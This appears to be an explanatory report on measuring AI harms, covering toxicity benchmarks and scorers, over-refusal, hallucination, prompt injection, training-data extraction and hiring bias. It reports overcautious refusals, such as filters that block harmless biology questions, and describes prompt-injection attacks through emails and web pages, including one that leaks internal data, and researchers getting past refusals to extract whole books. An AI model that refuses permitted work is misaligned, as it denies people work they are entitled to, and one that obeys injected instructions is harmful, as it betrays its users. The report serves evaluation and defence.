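*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) was the standard test for several years. It uses 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each sentence is cut in half, and language models continue the first half, which serves as the prompt. The test draws equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so toxic text is much more common in it than on the web. About 22% of the prompts are themselves toxic.

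Each model generated 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. The Perspective API, a free Google service, gave every continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated two measures from these scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

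| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, other prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |

It would be easy to misread the last column as showing that half of GPT-3's answers to harmless prompts were toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk $p$, then

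$$1 - (1-p)^{25} = 0.5, \quad \text{so } p \approx 2.7\%.$$

Some prompts are riskier than others, so the average rate per continuation could be higher than 2.7%, but it can't be lower.

Both measures also rise with the number of continuations. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 continuations and 0.65 for 100.

Judging a model by the worst of many tries makes sense for a product that answers millions of people. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, notes that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for applications. The paper also found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

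These figures are out of date because the models in the table had only been through pretraining. The test gives a model half a sentence to finish, which people rarely do with a modern chatbot, so a current model's score would be a poor guide to how it answers requests.

### The end of the Perspective API

*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, a notice from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw says demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and it won't help users move to another one.

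The closure affects a lot of research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to test their models' output and clean up training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

Perspective's scores were already hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without numbering each version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023)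 therefore advises caution when comparing results across studies.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. That was enough for a 20-token continuation, but abuse after that point in a long chatbot answer would not affect the score.

There is no single replacement. Hartmann and colleagues review the main candidates:

| Candidate | Advantage | Problem |
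|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | Anyone can keep a copy | Covers 7 languages, against Perspective's 18, and treats swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, with 13 categories | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models | The tester writes the definition | Results depend on the wording, which testers may not record |

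They recommend human labels where possible. They have also saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can check how closely a new tool's scores match them. But nobody will be able to score a new model's answers with Perspective, so a result from 2027 can't be properly compared with older ones.

### Errors that follow dialect, identity and language

Automatic scorers make some kinds of mistakes much more often than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were scored as toxic because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective too often flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs as toxic. It also missed hatred that a reader can recognise only with background knowledge.

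Toxicity scores for text in languages other than English can be too low or too high. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, but it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A chatbot could therefore seem safer in Hindi than in English only because the scorer misses more Hindi abuse. Outsiders can measure these gaps but can't explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training examples.

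The errors become harder to notice when a developer uses the same tool to filter training data and to test the finished model. If the tool removes harmless text in African American English, the model has less chance to learn the dialect. The test won't reveal that loss, and the model may even score better because of it, since the tool tends to mark the dialect as toxic.

When toxic answers are rare, most of the answers a scorer flags may be harmless, as with filters for poisoned documents. A tester can remove these false alarms by having people check every flagged answer, and can estimate how many toxic answers the scorer missed by having them check a random sample of the rest.

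The scorer's accuracy on human writing may not carry over to a model's output. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that Perspective agreed with the researchers' own judgements on 88% of 100 web documents but 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason to test a scorer on the kind of text it will score.

### Disagreement among models and people

Many testers now use a language model as the judge. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six such judges the same answers in six languages. Some were answers to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. Others contained advice in regulated fields such as finance, or decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

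The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters because two judges who each call 90% of answers safe at random will still agree 82% of the time.

The judges' agreement on whether an answer was safe, measured by alpha, was between 0.42 and 0.61 for violence and similar subjects, depending on the language. For regulated advice and decisions, alpha was about zero in every language, even though the judges gave matching verdicts 74% of the time in English. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. This is a disagreement about what counts as unsafe, so adding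 more judges wouldn't resolve it.

Judges can also be inconsistent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded answers without changing their meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched only 78% of the time. The study had no human labels, so it shows how much the judges disagree but not which is right. Newer judges may be more consistent.

People's backgrounds and beliefs affect what they label toxic. Testers often combine several people's ratings into one label, so a comment that three of five people call toxic gets the same label as one that all five do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of model judges, finds that combining ratings this way often makes a model appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. Reporting the split, or giving separate results for the cases on which people agreed, is more informative.

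### What developers and MLCommons report

Developers publish safety results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests that use difficult conversations based on real use, including cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI tests the model without the product's additional safeguards, and reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety tests. Astra did slightly worse on hate when requests combined text and images, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

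Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high proportion of single harmful requests. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, Anthropic found that some responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm were worse than before. It largely corrected these by changing the system prompt on its own website. A company that builds a product on the same model without that prompt might not get the correction.

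Both developers' results come from harmful or difficult requests, so they don't give the share of everyday answers that are toxic. OpenAI says explicitly that its error rates don't represent average use. To convert such a result, a developer would need to know how common the difficult requests are. If they made up 1 in 1,000 requests and the model failed on 5% of them, they would account for 50 bad answers per million:

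$$0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00005.$$

The results also apply only to the versions tested. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November 2026.

AILuminate is a benchmark that gives buyers a comparison the developers don't run themselves. It comes from a non-profit consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, and is described in MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. It covers 12 kinds of hazard. Developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts, and the official test uses another 12,000 private ones. A group of evaluator models flags answers that break the rules. Each system gets a grade on a five-point scale, both overall and for each hazard.

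Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under normal conditions, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreak attempts. A buyer whose product is open to the public should therefore look for results from both conditions.

According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means that a system presents no more risk than a reference group of available models, within what the test covers. If all of those models often wrote abuse in some situation, a system that did the same could still get a good grade. MLCommons also cautions that the prompts aren't real users' requests, and that results vary considerably because of the choice of prompts and the automatic scoring.

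### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request never writes anything toxic, so a toxicity rate is incomplete without the over-refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests. Testers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a moderator asking what a slur means. OpenAI reports that Astra was safer on harmful requests than earlier models and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Anthropic says Opus 5's over-refusal rate was among the lowest of recent models.

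Those results can miss refusals by separate filters around the model. Fable 5's biology filters are an example, though they have little to do with toxic text. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" switched the user to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August.

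Anthropic had accepted the false alarms because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. That argument is much weaker for insults, because letting one through usually does less damage. Mistakenly blocking discussions of racism or sexuality also does harm, mainly to the people the filter is supposed to protect.

Testers count these cases differently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, included the substitute model's answers in Fable 5's scores. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores with those answers and a second set that counted every refusal as a failure. People who test for toxicity face the same choice, because a polite answer from the substitute doesn't show how the original model would have responded.

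### Why scores from different developers can't be ranked

If one developer reports 99% safe answers and another reports 95%, the second model may be safer. Its developer may have used harder prompts, tested with the filters off or applied a stricter definition of "safe".

Testing with prompts that a developer's own models failed on can distort comparisons with other models. OpenAI built its difficult test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and a competitor's model might do well on those cases because its weaknesses lie elsewhere. Such a test can also exaggerate progress, since some failures are partly chance. If a model answers a prompt badly one time in ten and the tester happens to save that case, the same model will usually do better on it next time.

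OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where older models do worse partly because the attacks were designed to defeat them. To check that Astra's improvement was more general, OpenAI produced half of the attacks with a system it hadn't used to generate training data. The company also says that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, prompts and graders change.

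A fair comparison would use the same fresh prompts, number of tries and scorer for both models, and would report over-refusal for each. The difference would also have to be larger than chance could easily explain. For example, if two equally toxic models each gave 3,000 answers and 18 of the 6,000 were toxic, one model would have at least twice as many toxic answers as the other (12 and 6, or a wider split) about a quarter of the time.

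### What no toxic answers in 3,000 means

A test that finds no toxic answers doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none in 3,000 independent trials would be

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3{,}000} \approx 5\%.$$

If a test of about 3,000 outputs finds no toxic ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit comes from the rule of three, a shortcut that approximates the upper limit as 3 divided by the number of outputs tested.

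Very low rates still matter for a widely used product. If one answer in 10,000 is toxic, a billion answers will include

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 100{,}000$$

toxic ones. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so two questions from each would have produced a billion answers in a week. At a rate of 0.1%, which the clean test can't rule out, there would be a million toxic answers. A model with the lower rate of one in 10,000 would get through a test of 3,000 without a single toxic answer about 74% of the time.

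These calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of real requests and that the scorer makes no mistakes. They also require 3,000 separate prompts. If the tester asks 300 questions ten times each and each question gives the same result every time, the test counts as only 300 trials, and the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

### What a regulator's pass mark shows

A pass mark on a fixed test can identify a very bad model. Under China's 90% mark, for example, a model that answers only 80% of the question bank acceptably has almost no chance of passing, even when tested on the minimum sample of 1,000 questions.

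The test is less decisive near the mark. A model whose true rate is 89% would pass about 17% of the time. If its developer could try five times with a new random sample each time, the chance of passing at least once would be

$$1 - 0.83^5 \approx 61\%.$$

A regulator should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the developer to report all of them.

Passing a toxicity test shows that one version of a model, with certain settings, gave enough acceptable answers to one set of questions, according to one scorer. It doesn't show how often the model will produce toxic text in use, where requests differ from the test questions and a later update may change its answers. If the questions are public, a developer can train the model on them and raise its score without improving its answers to other questions. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk.

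To be reasonably confident that a model gives toxic answers to fewer than one in 10,000 realistic prompts, a regulator would need to see about 30,000 answers with no toxic ones among them. At 30 seconds per answer, people could check them in 250 hours. A large developer could afford that, but it would be hard to repeat after every update. Random samples of real conversations, collected with protection for users' privacy, would include requests that the test's designers didn't think of.

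## Testing four other harms that the lists name

Lists of AI harms often also include false statements, hidden instructions, memorised training data and unequal treatment of groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses the evidence on false statements and hidden instructions. It covers only risks at the frontier of AI, so it leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) covered. The omission therefore doesn't imply that the evidence on those subjects is weak.

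### False statements made with confidence

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. It differs from an outdated answer, which used to be true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors first to pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to a birthday. It can only learn the date from its training data, where many birthdays appear once or not at all. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be missing from the data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

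The exact result is

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, $m$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $N$ the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and it is usually small after pretraining. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With a billion training examples and $\delta$ near zero, the two middle terms take off only about one percentage point, so the minimum is about 19%.

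This result doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a model in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score.

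Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits that it doesn't know the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The guesser wins by 70 to 60, although it has made 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to gain

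$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points by answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, each mistake costs nine points. The cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser scores $70 - 30 \times 9 = -200$.

Kalai and colleagues prove their argument about pretraining, but only for a simplified world of unconnected facts. Their argument about benchmarks is plausible, but they didn't test it with an experiment, such as training one model with the usual grading and another with penalties to see how much difference the grading makes.

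Artificial Analysis' benchmark, which covers more than 40 topics, does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at the benchmark's launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By the time GPT-5.5 was a leading model, Artificial Analysis reported that the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, from a version of Grok.

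That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it should decline. A model with 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 17% would give wrong answers to 8.5% of all questions. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. The Index covers AA-Omniscience, and if the range comes from that benchmark, it doesn't mean that 94% of any model's answers are false.

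The questions are also deliberately hard, and models cannot search the web during the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Comparing an earlier score with a later one would therefore make models look worse than they are.

Letting a model search for documents reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The study tested products from 2024, so current tools may do better.

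Invented citations in court filings are the best-documented real cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected 2,334 cases worldwide. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives his counts for 2026:

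| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to late November | 117 |

At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The counts fit that explanation, but lawyers may also have become more careful, and some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet.

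The counts also don't show how often AI invents a citation. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few exceptions. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing.

Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but professionals make the same mistake. A British prosecutor cited a non-existent case in the High Court in 2026. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer in a web search. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case over false citations, then ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In Delaware, two lawyers had to pay sanctions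 of $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues conclude that hallucinations have generally become less likely, but that no combination of methods makes models reliable enough for critical uses. They also cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

A buyer can ask a supplier what shares of the questions in a single test the product answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. Accuracy alone does not show how often the product guesses, and a product could have a low error rate because it declines nearly everything. The test should cover the buyer's own subject and be run on the finished product, with search switched on if customers will have it.

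Testing should also include questions about things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about invented concepts, so any confident description must be false. Models behaved similarly on these and on real but rare concepts, which makes the test useful in law and medicine, where many terms are rare and answer keys are scarce. Anyone can use free court records to check whether a cited case exists, but someone still has to read it, because a real case may not support the point it is cited for.

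### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material, such as a web page, an email or a database entry, that a model will read while doing another task. The model then follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This differs from planting a false claim on a web page, which can mislead a model without giving it a command.

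Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, usually with markers that show where each part begins. Post-training teaches the model to give less weight to instructions in a fetched page, but this is a learned tendency, like refusing a harmful request, and it can fail on unfamiliar text.

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A well-written database program, for example, sends a command and a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) and warns that language models have no equivalent separation. It advises organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage rather than expect a complete fix.

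The model can't ignore every instruction in the text it reads, either. If a user says "do the tasks in this document", they want the model to follow the document's instructions. Whether the model should follow a particular instruction depends on what the user wanted, and an attacker can write one that looks like part of the task.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker's effort. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the best of the new attacks that specialists designed for that model succeeded in 81%. A developer who tests only with published attacks could report a rate far below what a determined attacker would achieve.

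The number of tries matters too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan:

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

If every try against Opus 4.5 had the same independent chance of success, the rate after 100 tries would be

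$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 99\%.$$

The measured rate was 63%, so the model resisted some scenarios almost completely and was weak in others. An attacker who can choose the scenario will look for one where the model is weak. All three models have since been replaced, and Anthropic chose which comparison to publish. The table is therefore better evidence about the effect of repeated tries than about which company's current model is safest.

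Bengio, Clare and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from developers' reports on models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over that period but remained relatively high. They also mention a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They consider prompt injection particularly hard to defend against because the instructions are in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

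Evidence from real use is thinner than evidence from tests. The best-documented attempts are the "Summarize with AI" buttons with hidden instructions, which Microsoft found 31 companies using to get better recommendations rather than to steal data. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security described a more serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called EchoLeak. A single email could have made the assistant send out an organisation's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The case shows that a widely used product was open to such an attack, but not that anyone outside the research team carried one out.

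A buyer should ask for a test of the whole product, with the tools and permissions it will have in use. A model that only summarises web pages can do little harm if an injection succeeds, while one that can also read email and send messages could leak private emails. The results should include the attacks' success rate after one, ten and 100 tries, whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product, and how often the product still completed its normal tasks.

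As with toxic output, a test that finds nothing doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Limiting an agent's permissions, which limits the damage a backdoor can do, is therefore just as useful against prompt injection.

### Training text that a model can recite

Memorisation means that a model's weights store a piece of training data in some form, and extraction means that the model reproduces it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) stresses the difference because a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

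Repetition is a main cause. Each time a model trains on a passage, it assigns a higher probability to each token that comes next, and these probabilities multiply. For a passage of 50 tokens, raising the average probability per token from 90% to 99% changes the chance of exact reproduction from

$$0.90^{50} \approx 0.5\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

A modest improvement on each token can therefore make a model usually reproduce a passage that it would otherwise almost never reproduce. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found a similarly steep effect in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). When a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once.

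Removing duplicate pages helps, but it can't remove every copy of a famous text, because thousands of otherwise different pages may quote the same paragraph of a bestseller.

The most striking recent measurements come from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. They counted only long passages that matched the original nearly word for word. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

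| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to get round refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and reported the ones that worked best. The results also aren't typical of books in general, because most of the eleven in-copyright books tested were chosen because an open model had memorised them heavily. Most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of two. The study is strong evidence that a commercial model can contain almost an entire book, but we can infer little from it about ordinary novels.

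The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, their method still worked on some of the systems.

Cooper, one of the researchers, has since criticised a more sweeping result from another team's paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The paper counted any matching run of five words, while researchers normally require about 50 tokens, or 37 words. For a book divided into 300 excerpts, the method would generate 30,000 texts, totalling about 100 times the book's length. Phrases such as "two cups on the table" will turn up in that much text even if the model has never seen the book.

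The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could give away some of the wording. The paper reported some matches of hundreds of words in a row, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more memorised text, so the dispute is about the measurement. The paper lacks a control, such as the same procedure on a book published after the model's training data ended. If that book also scored 60%, most of the 85–90% would not be evidence of memorisation. Cooper made the criticism public because people planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the figure.

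Courts have so far reached different conclusions about memorisation. Ahmed and colleagues summarise two American judgments from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which found that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the writers who sued had not produced convincing evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Measurements like those for *Harry Potter* could therefore matter in a later case. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* concerned pirated copies of books, not what its models could output.

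In November 2025, a German court went further in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed. If the ruling stands, filtering lyrics out of a chatbot's output may not be enough to avoid infringement in Germany, because the model itself could still count as an unlawful copy.

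Extraction doesn't by itself show that an author lost money. US courts also consider market substitution, which is whether people could use the copy instead of buying the original. An author is unlikely to lose a sale if reading the book through a chatbot means spending hours getting past its refusals. Lost sales would be more likely if the chatbot recited chapters on request.

For copyrighted text, a buyer or regulator can ask for an extraction test that counts only matches of at least 50 tokens and includes texts that the model can't have seen. The developer should run it with the product's filters on, to show what users can get, and again with them off, for a result closer to what the model contains.

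Private data needs a different test, because a phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records could add invented patients with random ten-digit phone numbers, some of them once and others ten or 100 times. If the finished model reproduces an invented patient's number, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. The test also shows how many repetitions make the model likely to reveal a number, without exposing a real patient's data.

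### Different decisions for different groups

A model treats groups unequally if its answers or decisions depend on someone's race, sex, age or dialect when these should make no difference. To test for this, a researcher changes only the detail that signals which group someone belongs to. For example, the model might rate the same CV twice, once under a name common among Black women and once under a name common among white men.

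Models can acquire such differences from several sources. Web text links groups with particular jobs and traits, and a model trained to predict that text learns those links. People who rate answers in post-training add their own preferences. Developers then train against obvious bias, which can remove it, leave some of it or push the model too far in the other direction. The cause of a difference is therefore hard to guess from its direction.

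Recent results differ in direction. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower scores than white men. The gaps would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points, depending on the employer's cutoff score.

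Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid discrimination kept differences in interview rates small when the prompt was simple. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

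Human decisions show such gaps too. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 80,000 invented applications to large American employers and reported in 2022 that those with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a reply. The models' gaps are similar in size or larger, so replacing a recruiter with a model doesn't remove the problem. The comparison is loose, because an employer's reply and a model's score are different outcomes.

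Supporters of such a test point out that if only the name has changed, the name must have caused the difference, which ordinary hiring statistics can't establish. Critics reply that the result may not predict what happens in real hiring, because it may hold only for one prompt, one kind of job and one list of names. Karvonen and Marks's results support the critics on this point, since a model that passed the simple test failed the realistic one.

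A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race. A name swap can also miss unequal treatment based on other parts of a CV. For example, a model that marks down career breaks may disadvantage women on average, even if it gives identical scores to two CVs that differ only in the name.

The employer's cutoff adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a model scores two equally qualified groups on a bell curve, and the second group's scores are lower by a tenth of a standard deviation, a gap that few people would notice in individual scores:

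| Share of the favoured group that gets an interview | Share of the other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

American agencies have long used a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The same model would pass that check at an employer that interviews half of its applicants and fail it at one that interviews 1%. A supplier's claim that its model is fair is therefore incomplete unless it states the cutoff.

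The best-known legal case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies the allegations. The case isn't good evidence about language models, because the complaint concerns screening tools in use before chatbots became common.

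Nobody can say with confidence whether models have become fairer, because the standardised data needed to track this doesn't exist, according to Stanford HAI. The institute also notes that improving one quality of a model can worsen another, and that gains in privacy sometimes reduce fairness. There is strong evidence that a name can change a model's decision, but little evidence about how many people have lost jobs or loans as a result.

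An employer can ask the supplier to run the comparison with the employer's own job descriptions, prompt and cutoff, using many names for each group. Giving the same CVs to both groups makes the test much cheaper. Suppose that changing the name turns a rejection into an interview for 4% of CVs and an interview into a rejection for 2%, a net difference of two points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

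$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.06 - 0.02^2)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}170$$

A CV-screening test that used different CVs for each group would need about 9,800 per group if the interview rate were near 50%. The tester should also submit some CVs twice under the same name, since a model can change its decision by chance.

Once the system is in use, the employer has to compare interview rates by group. Those rates can't show what caused a difference, because real applicants differ in more than their names, but they can reveal problems that the name swap misses, such as the penalty for career breaks.
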